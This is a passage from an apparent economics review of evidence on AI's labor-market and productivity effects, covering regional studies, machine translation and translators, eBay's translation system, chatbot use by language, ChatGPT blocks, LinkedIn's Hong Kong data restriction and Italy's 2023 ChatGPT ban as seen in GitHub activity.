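| One standard deviation more AI | Employment rate 1 point lower | Employment rate 0.976 points lower |
| Ages with clear losses | Mainly 25–44 | 16–25 and 46 or older |
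| Workers with clear losses | Those without a degree, production workers | Middle-skill workers, high school graduates |

Some of the disagreement about age comes from definitions. Bonfiglioli and colleagues divide the number of employed 25- to 44-year-olds by the zone's whole population, so the figure falls in an aging zone even if everyone in that group keeps their job. Huang divides by the number of people of the same age, which seems the better choice. Both studies do find losses in manufacturing, though. That is a little surprising in the earlier study, because nearly all of the effect comes from AI adoption in other sectors. Factories may have lost business when their customers or suppliers automated. Or the instrument may reflect manufacturing leaving cities that were turning to services anyway.

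### Google Translate and translators

A narrower question, such as how one tool affects one occupation, is easier to answer. *Lost in translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) examines how Google Translate affected translators. Google released it as a phone app in 2010, and people in some places used it more than in others. The full study, by Llanos-Paredes and Frey, compares 695 US local labor markets and finds that employment growth for translators was worse where people used Google Translate more. The researchers support this result with an instrumental variable and a series of placebo regressions. They also find that better machine translation reduced demand for workers who speak Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French or German.

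Looking at one occupation makes it easier to rule out other explanations. A local recession hurts a city's accountants as well as its translators, but machine translation should mostly hurt translators. However, the study doesn't show what happened to total employment, since some of those who gave up translating presumably found other work. In an essay for Convoco, the researchers note that the US translation industry still grew from $33.5 billion to $37 billion between 2012 and 2021.

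The main objection is to the measure of use, which is regional search interest in Google Translate. In *Is Google Translate Replacing Translators?*, Gomes reports that Gabriel Fairman, founder of the translation-technology company wxrks, objects that searches do not reflect how the industry works. A student checking homework counts as much as a law firm that has stopped paying for translations. A company may also buy its translations from an agency that employs people in another city.

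The objection is fair but doesn't invalidate the study by itself. If searches were just a noisy measure of use at work, the noise would normally push the estimate toward zero rather than create a false decline in translator jobs. The greater risk is that searches track something else that affects translators, such as immigration, which brings in both people who need translations and bilingual people who can supply them. The instrument solves this problem only if it is unrelated to immigration and similar changes.

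### Regions since ChatGPT

The regional evidence on generative AI is weaker. *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, a 2026 US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper by Makridis, Highfill and Samuels, has the most detailed data. It divides the economy into industries within states, such as finance in Utah. It then compares the share of workers in each group who use AI frequently, based on Gallup surveys from 2025 and early 2026, with the group's employment, earnings and output from 2016 to 2024.

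The method removes permanent differences between the groups, along with anything that affects an industry equally across the country in a given year. In effect, it compares finance in Utah with finance in Ohio, so a rise in interest rates that hits finance equally in both states does not affect the comparison. This is a considerable advantage over a shift-share design, which relies entirely on differences between industries.

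The groups with more AI use had stronger output growth after 2020. Their employment was also higher, but the estimates are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The output result disappears when the researchers use a separate survey of employers, which measures AI use only by industry.

Makridis and colleagues call their findings "descriptive rather than causal". They measure AI use after the period in which they measure output and jobs, so an industry that did well in 2021 may have had more money to spend on AI in 2025. The output gap also starts to open after 2020, while ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

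City unemployment rates are a cruder check. If generative AI were putting many office workers out of work, unemployment should have risen most in cities with many graduates and software firms. San Francisco, which also has high exposure on Huang's older measure, at first seems to fit this pattern. The figures below, in percent, are from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment Rates for Large Metropolitan Areas, Annual Averages*.

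| Area | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2022–2025 (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.3 | +0.7 |
| San Francisco | 3.0 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.4 | +1.4 |
| San Diego | 3.4 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4.6 | +1.2 |
| Riverside | 4.2 | 4.7 | 5.2 | 5.5 | +1.3 |
| Los Angeles | 4.6 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 5.3 | +0.7 |
| Fresno | 6.5 | 7.3 | 7.8 | 8.4 | +1.9 |
| Phoenix | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.8 | +0.5 |

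Unemployment rose by 0.7 points more in San Francisco than nationally. But it rose by 0.5 points less than in Fresno, the center of a California farming region, and by about the same amount as in Riverside, which is known more for warehouses than for software. Unemployment in Los Angeles, which also has high exposure on Huang's measure, rose no faster than nationally. Factors specific to California explain the San Francisco figure at least as well as AI does.

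The timing doesn't fit AI as the cause either. Nearly all of the relative rise came between 2022 and 2023, when San Francisco's unemployment rate went from 0.6 points below the national rate to level with it. Technology firms were then cutting staff they had hired during the pandemic, and for much of 2023 companies could not yet buy a business version of ChatGPT. From 2023 to 2025, as AI became far more capable and more widely used, unemployment rose by 0.8 points in San Francisco and 0.7 points nationally.

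In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) use monthly unemployment insurance records to estimate the risk of unemployment for each occupation in each location. They find an even earlier start, with the risk in AI-exposed occupations rising from early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out.

More recent figures show no clear pattern. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), the unemployment rate fell in 27 of the 56 largest metropolitan areas between June 2025 and June 2026 and rose in 26. It fell by 0.4 percentage points in Boston and rose by 0.6 in Austin, although both cities have many graduates and technology firms. It rose by 0.9 points in Birmingham, Alabama.

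These rates could still hide an effect of AI. They exclude people who stop looking for work, who made up about three-quarters of the fall in employment in the study by Bonfiglioli and colleagues. A citywide rate could also hide losses among young graduates, who are a small part of the workforce. But Fairlie and Wu find no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, either compared with earlier summers or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. They find some sign that it was higher in occupations suited to remote work. A study described in FOX 29's *Blame this, not AI, for rising unemployment among young college graduates* similarly estimates that remote work could account for up to 64% of the increase in young graduates' unemployment. Remote work could therefore raise unemployment in cities with many graduates even without AI.

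### From a regional gap to a national effect

Even a regional study that avoids all of these problems estimates only a relative effect. With two regions of equal size, the same gap can go with very different national effects:

| What AI does | Effect in high-AI region | Effect in low-AI region | Gap | National average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firms in the high-AI region replace workers and also take business from the low-AI region | −3 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
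| Jobs move from the high-AI region to the low-AI region | −1 | +1 | −2 | 0 |
| AI makes the whole country richer, and people everywhere spend more | +1 | +3 | −2 | +2 |

A researcher who compares the two regions gets −2 in every row, though AI destroys jobs in one case, creates them in another and merely moves them in the third. To see why, write the effect of AI on a region's employment as

$$\text{effect}_r = c + b \times \text{exposure}_r$$

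where b is the extra effect of each point of exposure and c is the effect that AI has on every region, however little AI that region uses. Subtracting one region from the other gives

$$\text{effect}_{\text{high}} - \text{effect}_{\text{low}} = b \times (\text{exposure}_{\text{high}} - \text{exposure}_{\text{low}})$$

and c has disappeared. The national average effect is c + b × average exposure, so it cannot be calculated without c. If the high-AI region has an exposure of 2 and the low-AI region 0, then b is −1 in all three rows of the table, while c is −1, +1 and +3.

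More data won't help, even from thousands of regions, because in a regression c becomes part of the constant term, together with recessions, aging and everything else that affected the whole country over the period.

The 0.6-point figure from Bonfiglioli and colleagues has this problem. They get it by multiplying b by average adoption, which gives the national effect only if c is zero. They say that their numbers "cannot be interpreted as a counterfactual exercise". *AI adoption and jobs*, the summary by the journal itself, Economic Policy, nevertheless says that AI adoption was responsible for a 0.6-point fall in the average location, compared with a scenario of no adoption.

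There are several reasons to think that c is not zero:

- **Trade.** Firms that use AI to undercut rivals in a low-AI region cost jobs there, but local businesses that buy the cheaper products can use the savings to expand. The effect on the low-AI region can therefore go either way.
- **Migration.** If people who lose their jobs in a high-AI region leave to look for work elsewhere, the employment rate there recovers and the rate in their new region may fall. The gap between the regions shrinks, even though the country has not regained any jobs.
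- **Remote work.** When a software company in San Francisco uses AI in place of a programmer who works from Boise, the AI use shows up in San Francisco and the lost job in Boise. The comparison then counts a loss from AI as a loss in the comparison group.
- **National demand.** Profits from AI go to shareholders all over the country, who spend some of them in local shops and restaurants. Likewise, if AI raises unemployment, the Federal Reserve may cut interest rates, which supports employment in every region.

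### Robots as a precedent

Economists have dealt with this problem before, when studying industrial robots. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) use a shift-share measure that combines the progress of robotics in each industry with the local industry mix. They find that employment and wages fell in commuting zones more exposed to robots, relative to less exposed zones. Before 1990, the zones that later became most exposed had followed the same trends as the rest.

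To estimate the national effect from these regional differences, Acemoglu and Restrepo build a model of many regions that trade with one another. In the model, robots take over some tasks, which reduces the demand for labor where they are installed. They also make goods cheaper, which partly benefits customers in other regions. The researchers set the model's parameters to reproduce the regional gap they observed, then use it to add up the effects across all regions. They estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowers a zone's employment rate by about 0.39 percentage points relative to other zones, but the national rate by only about 0.2 points.

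The regional data determine b, but c comes from the model's assumptions, such as how readily customers switch between goods from different regions and how much money each robot saves. A model with different assumptions could match the same regional gap and produce a different national effect.

Huang's study shows how much the regional and national effects of AI on employment can differ. It adapts Acemoglu and Restrepo's model so that firms choose whether to pay the upfront cost of adopting AI, and it sets the parameters to match the regional estimates for employment and wages. In the regional data, zones with one more AI-using firm per thousand have an employment rate about 0.75 points lower than other zones. In the model, the national effect of the same increase is between −0.20 points, about a quarter of the regional gap, and +0.15 points.

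Whether the effect is positive or negative depends mainly on how much cheaper AI is than the workers it replaces. An AI system that is only slightly cheaper still replaces the worker but generates little extra income. A much cheaper one lowers prices and raises incomes, which creates demand for work that AI can't do. Huang's main scenario assumes a saving of 27% and produces a national gain of 0.14 points. The 27% comes from experiments with generative AI in writing and customer service, but the regional data are about older technology. Huang acknowledges this mismatch and also tries smaller savings. The negative results come from those scenarios.

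The model's other predictions are hard to believe. In the main scenario, one additional AI-using firm per thousand raises national output by 5.45% and income from capital and profits by almost 30%. The model can probably reproduce such a large regional gap from such a small difference in adoption only if AI is extraordinarily powerful. If the regional estimate is too big because it includes the effects of other things, that error carries over into the national estimates.

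Huang's model also assumes that workers can't move to another region and leaves out remote work. These omissions matter more for AI than for robots, because a factory robot mostly replaces people who could have worked in that factory, while a company can use AI in one city to do work it used to buy from people in another.

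## Countries and languages with poorer access

Comparisons between regions are hard to interpret because regions with different industries face different shocks. Comparing languages avoids part of this problem. If a translation tool starts to work well in Spanish a year before it works well in Finnish, a researcher can compare Spanish and Finnish translation jobs on the same website in the same month. A slump across the whole website affects both languages equally, so it doesn't distort the comparison.

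Comparing translation work across languages is difference-in-differences with languages in place of regions, so it still assumes that demand for Spanish and Finnish translation would have followed parallel trends without the tool. But the researcher usually knows the exact date the tool became available in each language, and spillovers are smaller than between regions because a translator who loses Spanish work can't simply start translating Finnish.

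### eBay's translation system

In 2014 the online marketplace eBay replaced Bing Translator with its own machine-learning system. In *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?*, Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu (2018) study how the change affected American sellers' exports to Spanish-speaking Latin America. From May the new system translated buyers' searches into English, and from July it also translated the titles of items into Spanish.

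The treatment was therefore an improvement on an existing translation tool. eBay asked three linguists to judge translations of the 500 most common searches, and at least two of them accepted 91.4% of the new system's translations and 84.4% of Bing's. For "ropa femenina", for example, the new system gave "women's clothing" and Bing gave "clothes female".

The study compares US exports on eBay to the Spanish-speaking countries with those to everywhere else. The two had followed similar paths in the year before the change. In the six months after it, the number of items sold to the Spanish-speaking countries grew by 17.5% more. Revenue grew by a smaller margin, 13.1%, because prices fell slightly.

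American sellers may have sent Mexican buyers items that would otherwise have gone to buyers in China, which would make the comparison exaggerate the system's effect. The researchers therefore also compare eBay sales with total US exports to the same Latin American countries, because eBay is too small to change those totals much. This gives an estimate of 11.8%, not significantly different from the 13.1%. If eBay had just advertised more in Latin America, the researchers would expect an unusual rise in new buyers there, but they find none.

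The pattern of sales growth also suggests that translation caused the increase. Sales rose more for antiques and clothing, which sellers have to describe in words, than for standard products such as phones. They also rose more for cheap items, inexperienced buyers and listings with long titles.

The last of these patterns became the main design of the version published in 2019, which estimates that exports rose 10.9% overall. It compares listings with long and short titles sold to the same countries, so a recession in Mexico would bias the estimate only if it affected long-titled listings differently from short-titled ones. MIT News' *When machine learning packs an economic punch* reports that each additional word in the title raised trade by 1.06%. The online appendix (2019) still gives 17.5% for the comparison between countries, but as supporting evidence, because the new system may have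 affected some comparison countries too.

The appendix also shows how another event can interfere with such a comparison. eBay introduced its translation system for Russian in January 2014, shortly before Russia annexed Crimea and other countries imposed sanctions. Exports to Russia from English-speaking countries rose by 17.1% relative to exports from elsewhere, close to the Latin American figure. But exports of standardized products fell, which better translation can't explain.

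The eBay study measures trade, so it doesn't show whether American sellers hired anyone or whether Mexican shops lost customers. Brynjolfsson also told MIT News that the result may not generalize, because eBay could switch systems without changing much else, while most uses of AI require firms to reorganize first.

### Google's neural translation and freelance translators

Google made a larger improvement in 2016, when it began to replace the software behind Google Translate with a neural network. The new system made about 60% fewer errors than the old one on several popular language pairs, according to the company's own paper, *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016).

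Google moved languages to its new translation system at different dates in 2016 and 2017. In *AI-Driven Human Task Substitution*, Yilmaz, Naumovska and Aggarwal used these dates to study translation jobs on a large freelance website. They compared changes in the number of jobs between languages the new system covered and those it did not yet cover. In a 2023 version of the study, the number of regular translation jobs fell by 13–20%, according to the review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues. *AI-Driven Labor Substitution*, another earlier version, found a decline for individual translators as well as for the whole market, which makes it less likely that the total fell only because translators left the website.

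The researchers separate regular translation from transcreation, in which a translator adapts a text, such as an advertising slogan, to another culture. Google's system had no detectable effect on transcreation in the 2016–17 results. About six years later, ChatGPT reduced demand for both kinds of work by more than Google's system had reduced demand for regular translation. The earlier results were therefore a poor guide to how later AI would affect creative translation.

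Comparing languages gives more convincing evidence about Google's system than about ChatGPT, which became available in many languages on the same day. Studies of ChatGPT need a different comparison group, such as kinds of freelance work that AI does less well.

Google did not choose the order of languages at random, though. It had good reason to start with popular ones, which have more users and more text to train on. If freelance work in those languages was already slowing, perhaps because more translators were competing for it elsewhere, the comparison would overstate Google's effect. Transactions on one website are also not the same as employment. A translator with fewer jobs there may have found clients directly, or may have been paid to correct machine translations under another job title. Llanos-Paredes and Frey's study of US regions, which measures employment and has different possible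 biases, also finds losses for translators.

### Chatbot use by language

Chatbots also work better in some languages than in others, mostly because some have far more text in the training data. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) examines whether this affects which languages people use. It covers 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people had with Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. The sample includes up to 250 people from each country and leaves out anyone with fewer than five conversations.

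The researchers compare how often people used each language with how well AI models perform in it. They measure performance by the average score of 15 models on MMLU-ProX, which tests models on the same difficult exam questions in many languages. Languages that scored below about 65 were rare, generally with less than a hundredth of the use of English. This was true even of Arabic, which hundreds of millions of people speak. Above 65, use was higher and generally rose with the score. The average score was 64.6 for languages of Europe and the Americas, 58.1 for those of Asia and Oceania, and 41.3 for African languages, which people hardly used.

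A score of 65 is not a reliable threshold for when a chatbot becomes useful, because it comes from a smooth curve through at most 29 languages, and the scores are averages over many models rather than the score of the model people were using. High-scoring languages also tend to be spoken in richer countries, where people differ in other ways that affect how they use AI. Daepp and Slaughter call their study descriptive and note that models have since improved, particularly across languages.

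Many people whose language AI handles poorly still use it by switching to English. In much of Asia and Africa, the share of users who mostly wrote to Copilot in English was higher than the estimated share of the population who know English. This could mean that people who know English are more likely to use a chatbot, or that some people write in English despite knowing it badly.

Daepp and Slaughter suggest treating the release of better models as a natural experiment. When a new model performs much better in some languages, a researcher could check whether AI use rises more among speakers of those languages. Their proposal concerns AI use, but it could in principle extend to employment.

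### What a language study of employment would need

A study of this kind would first need a measured jump in quality for some languages and not others. Translation scores are a poor guide because, according to the eBay appendix, the standard automatic measure can't be compared across language pairs. A test such as MMLU-ProX is more suitable because it has the same questions in every language. But a new model is usually better in English too, so the treatment would be the difference in improvement between languages.

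The jump would also have to raise the use of AI at work, and much chatbot use has little to do with jobs. In two-thirds of the countries that Daepp and Slaughter studied, most users turned to Copilot mainly for schoolwork. Office workers who already used AI in English, probably including programmers, might change their habits little when it improved in their own language. Clerks and call center workers who serve local customers would be more affected.

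Finally, nothing else should have hit the same speakers' jobs at the same time. This is a demanding condition because the speakers of a language often live in one or two neighboring countries, with the same governments and trading partners. One way to relax it is to compare jobs that are more and less exposed to AI within each language group. In an invented example, a new model greatly improves in language A but not in language B:

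| Change in employment after the new model | Office jobs | Manual jobs | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speakers of language A | −3% | +1% | −4 |
| Speakers of language B | −1% | +1% | −2 |

The estimate is −4 − (−2) = −2 percentage points. A recession that reduced office and manual jobs equally in A's countries would not affect it. Neither would a worldwide rise in interest rates that reduced office jobs equally in both groups. That makes the design attractive for the dispute over American data, in which AI exposure and sensitivity to interest rates are hard to separate. The estimate would still be wrong if something else reduced office jobs in A's countries in particular, such as the closure of a large outsourcing company.

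Small effects would be hard to detect. Suppose the new model raises the share of A's office workers who use AI by 5 percentage points relative to B's, and one job is lost for every ten new users. Office employment would fall by only 0.5%. In many countries, that would be hard to distinguish from noise in labor surveys. Data on more workers would help only up to a point, because everyone who speaks A gets the better model at once. Even a million speakers of A provide only one example of a language that got a better model. A convincing study would need many languages that got better models at different times.

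Trade causes another problem. The eBay system helped Spanish-speaking buyers, but the additional sales went to American sellers. If AI becomes good enough in language A for foreign companies to serve its speakers, office workers in countries that speak A could lose jobs even if none of their own employers used AI. AI would have caused those losses, but a researcher would be wrong to attribute them to local workers' use of it. If the foreign companies were in countries that speak B and hired more people there, comparing the two groups of countries would also overstate the losses in the first group.

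No such study of chatbots and employment is well known. The work on Google's neural system is the closest precedent, but it covers one occupation on one website and counts jobs posted there instead of people employed.

### Countries where ChatGPT is unavailable

OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in several countries, including China, Russia and Iran. Many people there use it anyway, so these countries are not a clean comparison group without ChatGPT. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) look for signs of ChatGPT in the abstracts of scientific preprints, which are papers posted online before journal publication.

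Researchers took thousands of abstracts written before ChatGPT existed, had ChatGPT polish them, and trained a program to tell the two versions apart. ChatGPT's versions used words such as "delve" and "intricate" more often. The researchers then ran the program on preprints posted up to March 2024. They counted a preprint as coming from a blocked country only if none of its authors had legal access, and they adjusted for changes in access such as Italy's temporary ban.

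By August 2023 the program detected ChatGPT in about 22% of preprints from China and 11% from countries with legal access. Over the whole period after ChatGPT's release, the rate in blocked countries was 7.9 percentage points higher in biology and medicine and 2.2 points higher in a sample from computing, physics, mathematics and other fields. Chinese chatbots are unlikely to explain the gap, because it appeared before Baidu's Ernie Bot, the first major legal chatbot in China, opened to the general public at the end of August 2023.

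The program also doesn't seem to misclassify Chinese scientists' own English as ChatGPT's. Before ChatGPT came out, it wrongly flagged 2.4% of biomedical preprints from blocked countries and 2.0% of those from other countries. In the other fields, false alarms were less common for blocked countries than for others. But the program only detects help with writing, so it would underestimate ChatGPT use in open countries if scientists there used it mainly to write code or search for ideas.

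In the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, detected use of ChatGPT in preprints did not differ significantly between blocked and open countries. This is weak evidence that blocks had no effect. Scientists had written many of the preprints before ChatGPT came out, so there was little use for a block to reduce, and false positives from the detection program could easily have hidden a gap.

The later results show that the block did not keep ChatGPT out, but use in China might have been even higher without the block. Scientists who write in a second language have more reason to want help with English. Bao and colleagues try to allow for this by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and still find use 2.2 points higher in the blocked ones. But more than 80% of the preprints from blocked countries come from China, so the comparison is largely between China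 and its neighbors, which may differ in how much their scientists want to use AI.

People in blocked countries can buy ready-made accounts, foreign phone numbers and connections that appear to come from abroad. Comparisons based on official availability can therefore greatly understate AI's effect. Suppose AI raises the output of everyone who uses it by 10%, and 30% of workers use it in an open country and 20% in a blocked one. AI then raises output by 3% in the open country and 2% in the blocked one. A researcher who compares the two countries and assumes that nobody in the blocked one uses AI will estimate an effect of 1%, a third of the true effect in the open country.

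The estimate has the wrong sign if use is higher in the blocked country, as it was among these scientists. If 22% of workers use AI in the blocked country and 11% in the open one, AI raises output by 2.2% in the blocked country and 1.1% in the open one. The researcher would conclude that AI had reduced output by 1.1%.

Researchers could address this by measuring use in both countries and treating availability as an instrument. In the first example, dividing the 1% difference in output by the 10-point difference in use gives the correct effect of 10%. As with a license lottery, though, the estimate would apply only to people whose use depends on access, here those whom the block deters. Bao and colleagues cite research on digital piracy which suggests that restrictions discourage casual users more than committed ones. The people who benefit most from AI may get around the block, and the estimate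 would then leave them out. Availability is also a doubtful instrument because China, Russia and Iran differ from open countries in many other ways that affect output.

### LinkedIn's training data in Hong Kong

*The Efficiency Costs of Information Assurance in AI-Enabled Labor Markets* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures what happened in the labor market when a data restriction applied to one place and not another. LinkedIn stopped using its Hong Kong members' data to train its generative AI models. Employers and job seekers in Hong Kong could still use the site, and their access to ChatGPT and other AI tools did not change. The study therefore estimates how much local training data matter to a job-matching service. It provides little evidence on what happens when employers use AI to do the work itself.

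In August 2024, LinkedIn began using members' profiles, posts and activity to train AI. Hong Kong's privacy regulator objected, and LinkedIn stopped using data from members there on October 11, 2024, then resumed on November 3, 2025. Singapore had no interruption, so the researchers compare firms in the two cities over the 12 months before and after October 2024. They use data from Revelio Labs, which collects professional profiles and job ads.

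| Outcome | Average | Change in Hong Kong relative to Singapore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workers joining or leaving a firm each month, as a share of its staff | 1.36% | +0.20 points |
| Average time in a job | 573 days | −3.8 days |
| Time a job ad stays up | 31 days | +3.4 days |
| Share of job ads matched to a new hire | 24.9% | −1.4 points |

Wages also fell by about 2%. Chen and colleagues conclude that LinkedIn's recommendations got worse without local data, so firms took longer to find people and found less suitable people. They can't observe the recommendations directly, but complaints about recommendations in Hong Kong users' app reviews rose after the restriction and fell back when it ended. The share of job ads matched to a hire also recovered. The effects on turnover and time in a job were larger at small firms, which are more likely to recruit only through LinkedIn.

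The restriction began and ended on known dates, which helps because few other causes would reverse at the same time. But the study has one treated city and, in its main results, one comparison city. The thousands of firms in each city make the estimates look precise, yet anything else that changed in Hong Kong or Singapore in late 2024 could produce the same gap.

The results are also less stable than the researchers suggest. When they add South Korea, Taiwan and Japan to the comparison group, the increase in turnover shrinks from 0.20 points to 0.02, although they describe the results as "quantitatively similar". The reduction in time spent in a job remains, at 5.1 days. They also test how often chance would produce an effect as large as theirs by repeatedly reassigning the treatment at random. But the test reassigns it among combinations of firm, month and industry, while the real restriction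 covered a whole city at once. With only five markets, Hong Kong would show the largest change one time in five by chance.

Another of the study's checks measures turnover after LinkedIn started using members' data in August 2024. Turnover immediately fell by about 0.4 points in both cities, nearly a third of its average level. For the new data to have caused this drop, LinkedIn would have had to train its models on it and improve its recommendations, and firms and workers would have had to respond, all within weeks. A seasonal dip in job changes seems at least as likely, and this check has no comparison group that would reveal one.

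Hong Kong firms also hired more workers relative to their size after the restriction, which is odd if recruiting had become harder. The fall in matched job ads fits the researchers' explanation better, especially since it reversed when LinkedIn resumed training on local data. But the fall, too, could reflect some other change in one of the two cities.

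## Bans and outages that cut access suddenly

When access disappears overnight, researchers can compare the same people's work a few days or weeks apart, before most of them have adjusted, whereas people under a lasting block have years to find ways around it. The best-studied case of a sudden cutoff is Italy, which lost ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, ChatGPT leaked data on users' conversations and subscribers' payments, according to the news agency AGI (*"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT*, 2023). Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante privacy, ordered OpenAI to stop processing data through ChatGPT in Italy (Liguori and Foco, *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, 2023). The authority's president issued the order alone under an urgent procedure, and its board ratified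 it on April 8 (Garante privacy, *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*, 2023).

OpenAI blocked Italian internet addresses on March 31. Italy's data protection authority, Garante privacy, then offered to suspend its order if OpenAI met its conditions by April 30, according to the authority's press release *ChatGPT*. Access returned on April 28, after OpenAI introduced age checks and let people object to the use of their data for training.

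The ban comes close to a true natural experiment. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, point out that the regulator acted over privacy rather than ChatGPT's economic effects, and gave no warning. If a government had banned ChatGPT because programmers were losing work, researchers could not separate the ban's effect from the trend that prompted it. The return of access provides a second test, since an effect of the ban should fade once the ban ends.

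Italy's ban on ChatGPT in April 2023 was a single event in one country. Anything else that affected Italy differently that month, such as the Easter holiday on April 9, would look like an effect of the ban. ChatGPT was also only four months old, and Italian programmers could still use GitHub Copilot. The ban therefore shows the effect of losing one new chatbot, which may differ from the effect of losing AI altogether.

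### Three estimates from GitHub

GitHub, which makes Copilot, is mainly a website where programmers store and share code. It records the time of every public action, so researchers can follow individual programmers from day to day. Three studies of the Italian ban use these records and reach different conclusions.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared just over 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. They reported that in the first two working days after Italy banned ChatGPT, Italian users became around 50% less likely to publish a release, a packaged version of a program that other people can download. The rate then recovered. The fall appeared only among users who listed a company or other organization on their profiles. On an average day 2.4% of them published a release, and the ban reduced this by 1.2 percentage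 points. Their total activity on GitHub did not fall detectably.

The 50% figure is uncertain. About 4,600 users in the sample listed an organization, so only about 110 of them, across all three countries, published a release on a typical day. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 10% to 90%. Developers can also easily put off a release for a day or two, and those who do may have written just as much code.

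The same economists later replaced this study with a larger one. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, follow more than 36,000 users and add Spain to the comparison group. They compare the Monday to Thursday just before the ban with the same days a week later. Their main outcome is whether a user did any productive work on GitHub that day, such as adding code. Italians became 2.7% more likely to do so relative to users in the other countries, with a confidence interval from about −4% to +9%. This rules out a general collapse but not a modest loss. The only clear fall was in the chance of closing an "issue" (a reported bug or a request for a change), which dropped by about a third, although the evidence is weaker after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested.

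Less experienced users, meaning those who joined GitHub in 2017 or later, became about 8% more likely to do productive work, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving these users code with errors they couldn't recognize. They cite an experiment in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were wrong and people overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They also acknowledge that ChatGPT may simply have distracted these users.

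Losing ChatGPT may not have made these users more productive. After correction for multiple tests, the rise in accepted changes remains significant, but the rise in output is no longer significant at the 5% level. A measure of the users' daily working time on GitHub also rose by about 16%, so they may have produced more partly by working longer. In a placebo test on the week before Easter 2022, when there was no ban, less experienced Italians' output rose by about 6.5% relative to other countries, nearly as much as in 2023. The researchers find the test reassuring because none of its estimates for output is significant, but newer Italian users may be busier before Easter.

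Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, follow 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal over a much longer period, from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it. For each week, they add up the pieces of code each user submitted, the changes they proposed to projects and the new projects they started. They also match Italians with French and Portuguese users who had similar profiles and activity before the ban.

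Italian users' output fell by 6.4% during the ban, relative to the matched users, and returned to its earlier level afterwards. The researchers conclude that access to ChatGPT raises productivity by 6.4%. Among novices, the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently, output fell by 15.2%. It did not change significantly for anyone else.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) | Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) | Bonabi and colleagues |
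| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users | Over 8,000 | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Main period | 2 working days before and after | 4 working days before and after | 8 weeks before, 4 during, 4 after |
| Outcome | Published a release that day | Did any productive work that day | Contributions per week |
| All users | About −50%, only among those listing an organization | No clear change | −6.4% |
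| Newer users | Not studied by experience in the same way | About +8% | −15.2% |

The weekly figures in the longest study suggest that the 6.4% estimate may be somewhat too high. Seven and eight weeks before the ban, Italian output was about 6% higher, relative to the comparison group, than in the last week before it. None of the earlier weeks differs significantly from that last week, so the study passes the usual check for parallel trends. But most of the decline from those early weeks happened before anyone lost ChatGPT. A rough average of the weekly estimates gives a fall of about 4% if the baseline is the last four weeks before the ban instead of all eight.

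The fall during the ban was also uneven:

| Week of the ban | Change in Italian output relative to the last week before it |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | −7.9% |
| 2 | −2.9% |
| 3 | −0.7% |
| 4 | −7.4% |

The effect came back in the fourth week, though it should have stayed small if people were learning to manage without ChatGPT or finding ways to reach it. That week included Liberation Day, an Italian public holiday. It fell on a Tuesday, and many people also take the Monday off when that happens. Bonabi and colleagues control for official holidays but not for the extra days people add to them.

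### Why the GitHub studies disagree

The 50% fall is the easiest to explain because it concerns a rare event over two days, and most other measures in the same study show no significant change. It does not show that Italy lost half of its programming.

The gap between the two larger studies is harder to explain. Bonabi and colleagues attribute it to the earlier study's short window, since people plan, write and test software over weeks. That can't be the main reason, because they estimate a fall of 7.9% in the first week, which includes all four days that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied.

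The choice of outcome may matter more. A programmer who submits five pieces of code in a day instead of eight still counts as active, so a yes-or-no measure misses the drop in output. However, Kreitmeir and Raschky report similar patterns when they count actions. Another difference is that they leave out weekends, when many hobbyists presumably write code. The comparison countries are a less likely explanation, because the results change little when Kreitmeir and Raschky drop Austria, France or Spain in turn, though they never drop Portugal.

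The two studies found opposite effects on newer users. They define this group differently, since someone who joined GitHub in early 2017 had six years of experience by the ban and would not count as a novice in the other study. This could explain the conflict if ChatGPT helped real beginners but hindered people with a few years' experience, but Bonabi and colleagues' middle group shows a fall of 5%, which is not significant and is in the wrong direction for this explanation. It is still unclear whether ChatGPT helped or hurt less experienced programmers in early 2023.

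A loss of a few percent of output seems most plausible for programmers as a whole, mostly because the longer study shows output recovering when access returned. Even that range is less certain than the published margins of error imply, because both larger studies treat Italian users as thousands of separate tests. Those users all lost access on the same day, and anything else that happened in Italy that April could have affected them all.

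Bonabi and colleagues' results on other outcomes are weaker. Italians took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages during the ban, but the drop is significant only at the 10% level. The researchers also report that access raises knowledge sharing, such as reviewing other people's code, by 9.6%. That estimate comes from the weeks after the ban, when sharing was higher than before the ban. If ChatGPT had been supporting sharing, it should have fallen during the ban, but it did not fall significantly.

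### Allowing for evasion

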